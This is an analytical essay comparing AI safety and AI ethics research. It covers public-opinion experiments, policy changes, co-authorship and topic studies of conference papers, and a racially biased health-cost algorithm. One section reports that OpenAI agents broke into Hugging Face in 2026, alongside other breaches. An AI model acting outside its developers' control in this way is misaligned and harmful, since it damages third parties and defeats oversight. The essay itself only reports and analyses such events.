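The best evidence is about what worries the public about AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across groups.

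Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines in points on each scale. The third experiment reused measures from the first two.

| What participants rated | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
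| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk, but only the fall of 0.42 points supports the distraction claim. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall was just short of the usual threshold for significance. The third experiment did not reproduce the fall. Its published figures imply that the true effect was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely.

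The evidence for spillover is also weak. In the first experiment, extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, but in the third the effect was smaller and not significant after the correction. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about discrimination or misinformation. The experiment can't show what years of such headlines do. By 2024 many people in the control group had probably read about extinction already, which would hide some of the effect. Participants could also give every risk a high rating, whereas an editor has limited space on the front page. Hoes put the finding more cautiously than the paper's title did when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically"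 draw attention away from present problems.

Extinction may not compete strongly for public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They believe warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public engagement with AI, so they were looking for messages that would engage people. Their advice to campaigners still raises a difficulty for the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, because it gives people who fear a catastrophe a reason to talk about those harms.

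### What governments did

Public concern matters partly because it influences governments, but a government can neglect a problem that worries most voters. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show whether institutions' agendas, funding and expertise are affected. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

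The European Union's AI Act allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, and listed recruitment software as high-risk. The pause letter and the extinction statement appeared while legislators were negotiating. The final law of 2024 still lists recruitment software as high-risk, although the duties for it have not yet taken effect, and it adds duties for the most capable general-purpose models. The new concern therefore did not replace the old one in the text. Nobody can tell from the law whether legislators would have written better hiring rules if they had not spent time on general-purpose models.

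American states have also legislated on both present harms and catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. In September 2025 he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Two days later, California regulations took effect that apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated hiring systems.

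The international summits came to focus less on extinction, but they did not move much closer to the views of the critics at Bletchley. The 2025 meeting in Paris was called the AI Action Summit, and the 2026 meeting in New Delhi was called the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI.

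The critics' strongest evidence is that Britain's AI Safety Institute dropped a present harm, bias, from its focus and kept catastrophic risks. Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* lists testing advanced systems among the institute's original functions, for example by developing ways to analyse training data for bias. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on serious security risks, such as cyberattacks and help with making chemical or biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

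But the institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms too. The government had separated security risks from discrimination, not future harms from present ones. It wanted economic growth and good relations with an American administration that opposed work on bias, and these goals seem more likely to explain the change than warnings of extinction.

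The United States went further in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told the center to work on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. The new name dropped the word "safety" and the remit left out bias, as both fields lost ground to people who wanted fewer restrictions on AI.

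### Research and money

There is less evidence about research and money. Häggström describes an early study by Erich Grunewald, who looked at several indicators of support for AI ethics after the letters of spring 2023 and found that attention and resources grew substantially during the rest of the year. This is evidence against the idea that the letters drew attention and resources away from AI ethics. But GPT-4 came out in the same month as the pause letter and made people more interested in almost everything about AI, so AI ethics might have grown even faster without the letters. Both fields have also published more papers since then, but that can't show whether either would have published more without the other.

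Measuring whether AI safety diverts money from present harms requires knowing what donors would otherwise have funded. Open Philanthropy chose between causes by their expected benefit, so without AI safety it would probably have spent more of that money on pandemics or global health than on discrimination. The two fields are more likely to compete for money where one budget covers both, as at the National Science Foundation. Comparing successful and rejected applications there could show whether safety projects displaced fairness projects.

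Career choices may be the clearest case of diversion. Anyone who would have worked on discrimination but chose safety because 80,000 Hours considered it more neglected is a loss to AI ethics, though nobody knows how many people did this. The organisers of safety training programmes could find out by asking applicants what they would do if they were turned down.

### After the break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, groups of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. An opinion column in the Financial Express lists further breaches involving systems from Anthropic, Meta and Google. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei and the heads of other companies then called for slower development.

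Extinction was now a national political issue. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide from that month, describes an unlikely alliance between the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted slower development, a national regulator and an end to China's access to American AI.

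Commercial interests were easier to find on both sides than in 2023. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, called predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense". Venture capitalists said the leading companies wanted a slowdown to protect their position. A lawsuit filed in California on 18 September alleged that agreeing to a slowdown broke competition law.

According to Texas Public Radio's guide, AI ethicists still argued that society should focus on existing harms, and some still considered talk of superintelligence a distraction. They had added autonomous weapons and the environmental impact of data centres to their concerns about surveillance and biased job application systems. The guide's section on AI ethics names Gebru but quotes no ethicist. The Financial Express column surveys the views of a dozen executives, researchers and politicians, but it includes no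 ethicist and doesn't mention discrimination. Two articles are weak evidence, but they fit the pattern Crawford complained about ten years earlier.

The break-ins involved the concerns of both sides. Safety researchers had long warned that AI agents might act outside their developers' control, and Hugging Face had suffered a present harm. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots," said in 2023 that accountability lies with the builders of a system, not with the system. By that principle, OpenAI should answer for what its agents did, whether or not a later version could threaten humanity.

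Alarm about extinction may have drawn attention to some present harms. Bannon and his allies also talked about job losses and child safety, which worry a large share of voters. They were much less likely to campaign for the migrants and gig workers mentioned in DAIR's reply. If talk of extinction does draw attention to present harms, it may favor those that frighten the majority over those that affect a minority.

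The events of September 2026 could help test this, because the alarm rose suddenly and on a known date. A researcher could count news stories, legislative hearings and enforcement cases about discrimination by AI in the months before and after Coxon resigned, and do the same for job losses and child safety. She would also need to count stories on a subject unrelated to AI, because November's congressional elections would reduce coverage of many subjects.

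## How far apart the two fields are when measured

Most accounts of the distance between AI safety and AI ethics rely on open letters, interviews and public quarrels. Two large studies used conference papers instead. Roytburg and Miller examined who writes papers with whom. *Whose Safety?*, a preprint by Silva and Oduro (2026), compared the papers' topics and evidence. Both studies found a clear separation, but the size they measured depends partly on how they sorted the papers.

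### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, AI ethics and AI security. They searched these for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to filter out any of the 11,831 matching papers that were not mainly about either field, which left 6,442.

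They then scored each paper by the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list. A paper with only safety terms was labeled pure safety, one with only ethics terms was pure ethics, and one with both was mixed. Each author got one of the same labels, based on the scores of all their papers.

Roytburg and Miller built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, with a tie between any two who had written a paper together. They found that 83.1 per cent of ties joined people in the same group, a share known as *homophily*.

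Some of those ties would exist even if researchers ignored the boundary. The network has 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors, 2,236 in all. If they chose one another at random, the expected homophily would be:

(1,233 ÷ 2,236)² + (1,003 ÷ 2,236)² ≈ 0.51

The 51 per cent figure follows from Roytburg and Miller's author counts, though they do not give it themselves. Ties between the fields make up about 17 per cent of the total, about a third of the 49 per cent expected under random mixing.

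The calculation excludes the other 2,328 authors, 51 per cent of the network, who are classed as mixed. A single term can make an author mixed, so this share may overstate how many people work in both fields. A safety researcher who once wrote "misinformation" in an abstract might qualify, and people with many papers have more chances to use such a term.

It is also unclear how Roytburg and Miller counted mixed authors in the 83.1 per cent figure. Under their stated rule, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because the paper would have to contain only safety terms and only ethics terms. The ties between the fields must therefore involve mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller also report homophily of 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics, which gives exactly 83.1 per cent overall if the network has only two groups, so they may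 have assigned each mixed author to the field that author leaned towards. The random baseline calculated from these percentages is still about 51 per cent.

A more serious problem is that a paper two people write together also helps determine how each of them is labelled. Suppose two people have each written two papers, including one together that is purely about safety. Even if their other papers are purely about ethics, neither can lean towards ethics overall. Homophily would therefore probably exceed 51 per cent even if people chose co-authors without regard to field. Roytburg and Miller could remove this effect by labelling the two authors in each pair using only the papers they did not write together.

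Specialists in most subjects also write papers mainly with one another. Measuring homophily between fairness researchers and privacy researchers, both within AI ethics, would help show whether 83 per cent is unusual.

### Whether a few people hold the fields together

Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the fields as fragile. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety authors to ethics authors and found that 88.1 per cent of them passed through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors. (Their abstract attributes this to 5 per cent of papers, but the results are for authors.)

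They compared the real network with two artificial ones. In the first they kept every tie but shuffled the field labels among the authors. In the second they rewired the ties at random, leaving each author with the same number of co-authors. They then removed the best-connected authors from all three networks:

| Authors removed | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
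| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

*Share of chains between the fields that pass through the top 5 per cent of authors.*

Shuffling the labels removes any real division between the fields, but 86.4 per cent of the chains still pass through the top authors. The concentration therefore comes almost entirely from a general pattern in AI research collaboration, in which a few people have a great many co-authors.

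Removing 200 authors lowers the share of connections carried by the top 5 per cent of authors by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 in the artificial network with shuffled labels and 59 in the one with rewired ties. These figures, from Roytburg and Miller's own paper, contradict their statement that connections disappear much faster in the real network than in the artificial ones. They also point out that the share carried by the top 1 per cent falls to zero after 100 removals. But it falls to zero in both artificial networks too, and the top 1 per cent is only about 46 people, who were probably among the 100 removed.

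In the abstract of the version published in July 2026, Roytburg and Miller no longer claim that removing a few people dramatically increases segregation, though they still describe work across the fields as fragile.

Their figures on distance are better evidence of a gap. A chain of five steps or fewer connects 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled. But it connects 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety authors and only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics author is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety author than of another ethics author. Safety researchers seem to form a fairly dense network and ethics researchers a sparser one.

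### How fast each literature has grown

Silva and Oduro analysed 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same six years. They used a language model to classify each paper by its title and abstract as safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or other machine learning. After a second, more detailed reading, they kept only papers for which safety or ethics was a main goal, which left 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics.

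| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5% of all papers) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |

The number of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, and overtook the number of ethics papers in 2025. The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled, but the conferences nearly tripled in size, so ethics' share of papers changed little.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on LessWrong, gives similar figures for the three largest machine-learning conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.7 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.1 per cent in 2025, and to 8.3 per cent at the two conferences already held in 2026. The agreement is only a partial check, because the post used a related language model and nearly the same categories.

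According to the post, five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The search missed some links, but most of the new papers apparently came from researchers outside the community that Ahmed and her colleagues studied. Criticism of that community as insular may therefore not apply to much of the safety research now appearing at conferences.

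Growth looks slower under a broader definition. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a research group at Georgetown University, counts about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023. Annual output grew by 312 per cent over that period, but safety still made up only about 2 per cent of AI research. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* counts papers on "responsible AI", which covers both fairness and safety. These rose by 28.8 per cent at leading conferences between 2023 and 2024, while Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers more than tripled.

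Papers from the two fields also appear at some of the same conferences. Silva and Oduro found that 97 per cent of safety papers and 66 per cent of ethics papers were published at machine-learning and language-processing conferences. The separation is clearest at the three ethics conferences, which published only 63 safety papers in six years.

### What counts as evidence, and as harm

Silva and Oduro recorded the methods and evidence that each paper used. A paper could use several:

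| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Data from human participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Safety researchers study models and rarely study the people who use them. Ethics researchers at these conferences also rely mostly on automated metrics, and fewer than one paper in ten uses data from participants. An ethicist who spent a year interviewing recruiters about a hiring model would be unusual in either group.

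The widest gap is in mentions of harm to people or social groups, which appear in 11.3 per cent of safety abstracts and 77.8 per cent of ethics abstracts. Silva and Oduro's rules explain some of this gap. They define ethics as research on harm to people and groups, so a high figure for ethics is expected. They also do not count abstracts that mention only "harmful content" or catastrophic risk, so a paper on stopping a model from helping someone start a pandemic could count as mentioning no harm to people. The comparison still shows that few safety researchers name anyone who might be hurt in their abstracts.

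Few of the safety papers are about catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182, or 1.3 per cent, are mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or controlling AI systems that people cannot trust. Almost three quarters are about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

The 28 is probably too low. Each paper has one main topic, so a study that attacks a model to get instructions for a weapon may count as red-teaming. Silva and Oduro also left out the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers might publish tests of dangerous capabilities. The LessWrong post, which includes papers from 2026, assigns 101 of 2,328 safety papers to the same four topics, about 4 per cent. That share is still small, which fits Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's finding, from their review of 383 papers, that most safety research deals with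 ordinary failures.

### Race and the boundary between the fields

Silva and Oduro studied how AI research papers treat harm to Black people. They argue that AI cannot be safe while anti-Black racism goes unaddressed. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who holds that modern Western thought treats the wealthy white man as if he stood for all humanity. From this they derived three predictions about the papers and stated what result would contradict each one.

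All three held. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definition makes this partly inevitable, because it assigns most research on social bias in language models to ethics. They therefore also checked how papers about race in both fields describe the harm, and found that only 3 of 254 use the vocabulary of safety.

Silva and Oduro's most revealing examples are studies of measures meant to make models safer. Several papers found that toxic-language filters or alignment training harm speakers of African American English, and presented this as an ethical problem. So work on a filter that blocks abuse can count as safety research, while work on the harm done by the same filter counts as ethics. Ethics papers seldom name Black communities either. Silva and Oduro found 77 that do, 1.8 per cent of the ethics total.

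They are open about their views, which makes it easier to see where those views could affect the results. They wrote the definitions, and one of them settled disagreements between the language models. These choices don't account for the growth in safety papers, which the LessWrong post also found. The claim that safety researchers overlook racial harm because of whom they regard as human is an interpretation, and counting abstracts can't establish it. Safety researchers might also avoid the subject because another field already studies it.

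### How reliable the labels are

To check their labels, Silva and Oduro had a second language model repeat the work on a sample. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The models' agreement, corrected for chance (kappa), was 0.89 for the first sorting, 0.70 for whether an abstract mentions harm to people, and only 0.46 for whether safety or ethics was a main goal. The models agreed on 85 per cent of the main-goal decisions, but they would have agreed on about 72 per cent by chance because most papers passed.

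One of the researchers also reviewed 131 labels on which the models disagreed and agreed with the original model on 73 per cent of them. This review could not catch mistakes that both models made. The difference between 11.3 and 77.8 per cent is too large for moderate labelling errors to explain, but the count of papers on catastrophic topics could easily have been 20 or 50 instead of 28.

Roytburg and Miller's checks are weaker. Two people reviewed 120 of the language model's decisions about which papers to keep. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925, but that is exactly 111 divided by 120, so it appears to be the raw agreement rate. The review did not cover the safety and ethics scores, which came from the keywords.

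### Two meanings of "safety"

The two studies agree fairly well about which papers are ethics but much less about which are safety. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers that appear in both. They agreed with 81 per cent of the ethics labels given by Roytburg and Miller's language model, but with only 27 per cent of its 1,882 safety labels. They classed almost all the other papers it had labelled safety as reliability or other machine learning.

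Roytburg and Miller count research on making any model robust as AI safety. Silva and Oduro count only research connected to highly capable systems, for example through misalignment, misuse or loss of control. They chose this narrower definition because AI companies use it in their policies on catastrophic risk. A method that helps a hiring model recognise applications unlike its training data would count as safety research in the first study and reliability research in the second. Such a method would address distributional shift, one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so the narrower definition leaves out part of the field's early agenda.

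Many of the safety authors in Roytburg and Miller's network work on robustness and may have no particular interest in superintelligence. The 83 per cent is therefore evidence of how often such researchers write with people who study fairness or privacy. It is much weaker evidence of the distance between AI ethicists and people who worry about extinction, who could be further apart or closer together.

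### What conferences leave out

Both studies omit journals, books, preprints and forum posts. They would have excluded *Superintelligence*, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Barocas and Selbst's article on discrimination law and ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS even if these had appeared after 2020. They probably miss the most speculative safety research, much of which appears online, and the ethics research that relies most on interviews, history and law. Looking only at conference papers may therefore make the two fields seem more alike than they are.

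Co-authorship also doesn't measure influence, since a safety researcher can use a method from a fairness paper without ever meeting the people who wrote it. This kind of engagement also seems rare. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to their collection, classed 95 per cent of 3,555 papers as disengaged from the other field.

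## Problems the two fields share, and proposals for joint work

Many American health systems use prediction software to identify very ill patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used product in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* and found that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics can both regard this as a problem for their field, but they would describe it differently and start by fixing different things.

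### An algorithm that predicted costs

Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. The hospital automatically put forward the top 3 per cent for its programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

The software did not use race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But it predicted how much a patient would cost the following year, not how ill the patient would be. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Some probably found it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and others trusted doctors less. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black. So software that predicted costs correctly would underestimate how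 ill Black patients were.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. The Black share of the patients put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used patients' actual health, which no software could know in advance, so the researchers also trained three new models to predict different things:

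| What the model predicted | Black share of the top-scoring 3% | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

An AI safety researcher would call this a badly specified objective. The hospital wanted to find the sickest patients, but the software identified the most expensive ones. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly describes the problem as a misalignment between target and proxy. The fix is to change what the software predicts. When the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients, it found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of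 health and cost reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

An AI ethicist would say that a health system had discriminated against Black patients and that the software continued the pattern. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, attribute Black patients' lower costs to systemic racism that kept them from getting treatment. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists, compliance teams and clinicians may all have lacked the knowledge to spot the problem. This description implies that the health system should make care easier to get, let outsiders examine its software and train its staff to question the scores.

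A better target would get more sick Black patients into the programme, but it would not by itself close the $1,801 gap in spending on everyone else. Equal access to care would not immediately correct software trained on years of unequal spending. The researchers also needed skills from both fields to find and reduce the fault. Cost had looked like a good target in ordinary accuracy tests, and the fault appeared only when they compared the health of two groups. They then reduced it by changing the objective.

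### Where the research overlaps

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers to find out how common such shared problems are. The ethics papers came from FAccT and AIES, and the safety papers came from the two researchers' earlier review, from 35 laboratories and other organisations, and from some individual researchers. They drew up a list of risks for each field, and one of them used both lists to label every paper from its title and abstract. They counted a problem as shared if papers from one field often matched a risk on the other field's list.

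The health algorithm is an example of one shared problem, a system whose specification doesn't match what people need. The other six are:

| Problem | What ethics papers emphasise | What safety papers emphasise |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explanations that people can act on | Understanding and controlling a model through its internal workings |
| Benchmarks | Fair outcomes | Poor performance, misuse and capabilities nobody can control |
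| Governance | Liability and accountability | Reliability throughout a system's life |
| Data transparency | Where the data came from, and whether it is illegal or abusive | What a model memorises and how well it generalises |
| Distribution shift | Whether a model stays fair | Whether a model keeps working |
| Misuse | Unethical commands and, more recently, jailbreaking | Jailbreaking and poisoned training data |

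Other concerns appear almost entirely in one field. Ethics papers deal with software that manages workers, data collected without consent, and people who cannot challenge an automated decision. They are also the only ones that discuss involving affected people in a system's design. Safety papers deal with outsiders who tamper with an agent's reward, AI systems that collude, and systems that improve themselves, and only they discuss what the world might be like after AGI.

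The labels are a reasonable guide to what people study, but nobody checked them independently. Work in the same category can also have different purposes. For example, a rejected job applicant wants an explanation that tells her what to change or gives her grounds for an appeal, and a diagram of the hiring model's internal workings might do neither.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured the similarity of the two literatures by converting papers' titles and abstracts into numbers that represent their meaning. They found that the fields have become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper. They caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. Both fields now also study large language models, which could make their papers look similar even if their aims have not changed.

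### Four ways of treating the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then asked how each paper treats the other field. They used a language model to score how directly the paper engages with the other field's positions and how far it integrates the concerns of both, each on a scale from 1 to 4. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, which gives four modes:

- *Radical confrontation* (32 papers) is high engagement with low integration. An example is Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL, which argues that a focus on future threats obscures the harm current systems do.
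- *Critical bridging* (59 papers) is high on both. In one of these papers, Kush Varshney warns that open access to language-model alignment may be colonial if it costs too much.
- *Compartmentalised coexistence* (72 papers) is low engagement with high integration. The Asilomar principles were not part of the study, but they fit the description, since they list both fields' concerns side by side.
- *Disengagement* (3,373 papers) is low on both. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would probably count, because it lists fairness as a related problem and then leaves it alone.

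Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tension between the fields, but their scores cannot show whether a paper's silence is deliberate. A paper on fair lending that never mentions superintelligence scores low on both scales, though its authors may have had no reason to mention it. The 95 per cent figure for disengagement shows how rarely the fields discuss each other, but doesn't show that they are hostile.

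Ethics papers were confrontational more often than safety papers (1.5 per cent compared with 0.3 per cent), while safety papers were more likely to take a coexisting or bridging approach. This fits Häggström's impression that ethicists do most of the complaining.

These counts are small and uncertain. At first, the human and machine scores agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The researchers then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found the reasons convincing, which raised the kappas to 0.68 and 0.62 but made the check less independent. They also checked only 100 of the disengaged papers. If 1 per cent of all the disengaged papers were misclassified, about 34 papers would be in the wrong group, more than the whole confrontation group.

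The two fields meet most clearly on the question of whose values an AI system should follow. About a quarter of the bridging papers deal with learning or modelling rewards, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones. Some bridging papers use a safety method, such as a reward model trained on human preferences, to study an ethical question. Confrontational papers often dispute whether anyone can combine people's conflicting values into a single target. By contrast, none of the 59 bridging papers is about defending models against attack, which is the subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers.

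### Proposals for joint work

Early attempts to bring the fields together stressed that their subjects overlap. Häggström notes that Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing in 2019 about "near-term" and "long-term" concerns, pointed to grey areas and continuities between them. Few people would deny that these exist, but they give a funder little help in choosing between the two subjects when they compete for the same grant.

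Writing from the safety side, Critch and Krueger (2020) argued in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity's survival, but that solving some of their problems could help later. For example, a method that makes driverless cars safer might also work on more powerful systems, but if it didn't, it could give people a false sense of security. They also argued that unfairness and a lack of accountability usually don't endanger anyone's physical safety today, but could threaten humanity's survival once AI affects the whole world, just as badly governed human institutions can endanger the public.

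An ethicist might accept all of this but object to the reason it gives for caring about fairness. If research on hiring models did nothing for humanity's survival, the argument would provide no reason to continue it, although rejected applicants would still have a claim against the company. Critch and Krueger say that leaving other social issues out of their report is not a judgement about the importance of those issues.

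In work on accumulative existential risk, Kasirzadeh tries to avoid ranking either field's concerns above the other's. As Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh summarise it, today's algorithmic bias and a future loss of control lie on a continuum of unequal power and lost human agency. This gives both fields a reason to study who gains power from an AI system. But it is hard to show that the smaller harms add up. Thousands of unfair rejections, though a serious injustice, may never lead to a catastrophe, and a sudden catastrophe might not require any earlier injustice.

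In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues called for safety researchers to examine the people and institutions around a model as well as the model itself, as did Lazar and Nelson. The hospital is an example of why this matters, because its doctors could recommend patients whom the software had not put forward automatically. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme. They would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health from the same score groups. An evaluation of the software alone would not have shown how little the doctors corrected its results.

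Many ethicists already work this way, so adopting the proposal may require more change from safety researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say it is still unclear what "sociotechnical AI safety" means in practice or how it differs from other safety work. They also suspect the calls for it have produced papers that mention both fields' concerns without connecting them.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves propose that researchers work on particular shared problems, whether or not their communities or philosophies ever come together. Three of their suggestions are concrete enough to start on:

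- *Checking what tests measure.* Ethics researchers complain that tests of a model cannot show how it affects people's behaviour. Safety researchers have found that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may detect something simpler, such as the word "not". Both are asking whether a test measures what its designers claim.
- *Studying how safeguards interact.* Methods that reduce toxic language can make a model more biased against marginalised groups. There is also a mathematical proof that it is harder to make learning both robust and private than to achieve either alone.
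- *Studying many systems together.* Only six of the papers that engage with or integrate the other field deal with this. If thirty employers bought the same hiring model, one flaw could shut an applicant out of all thirty, and one successful attack could work on every copy.

A language model's coding of these papers suggests plenty of common ground. Of 1,254 positions it recorded on particular risks and remedies, 71 per cent were endorsements and only 1.4 per cent were rejections. But researchers can agree that discrimination and loss of control are both serious risks and still disagree strongly about which should get additional funding.

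Joint work also needs places where people from both fields can meet. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a new professional body, as an attempt to build a mixed community. They also suggest joint doctoral programmes, shared standards for peer review, and groups from both fields that test models together. An association can easily end up with separate panels on fairness and alignment, so that the two fields share an organisation without working together. Few researchers now write papers that cross the boundary, so one test would be whether the association's members start to do so.

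### The case against a merger

The health algorithm is an easy case for cooperation because the two repairs to it do not conflict. One harder case is whether to release powerful models for anyone to download. A safety researcher who fears that someone will use a model to make a weapon may want its developer to keep it private, while an ethicist who fears that a few companies will control AI may want it released. Better evidence about misuse would narrow this disagreement, but people would still have to decide how much danger to accept to limit those companies' power.

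Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that researchers should not try to settle every disagreement of this kind, because some reflect legitimate differences in values. They also think separate communities can pursue lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would weaken. Even confrontation can be useful, because it shows whose evidence counts and who gets to define a serious risk. For instance, Raji and Dobbe's criticism of "Concrete Problems" drew attention to failures that the paper's cleaning-robot example could not illustrate.

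A merger would also require deciding who sets the priorities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI companies to replace their separate safety and ethics teams with one. That team would have one budget, and a manager who accepted Bostrom's calculation about future lives would spend it very differently from one who counted only documented harm. Britain's AI Safety Institute originally covered both bias and catastrophic risks, and ministers dropped bias with a single announcement.

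Companies working in one field can take on the other's concerns without a formal merger of the two. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people in one field may borrow the other's language as cover while keeping their own methods and priorities. They also left funding and lobbying out of their study, and acknowledge that these may be the main causes of confrontation. If so, listing shared problems will not be enough to end it. Funders could help by using a separate budget to pay for joint projects, such as a study of how a new safety filter affects different groups of users. Neither field would then have to give up its own money or control of its agenda to take part.
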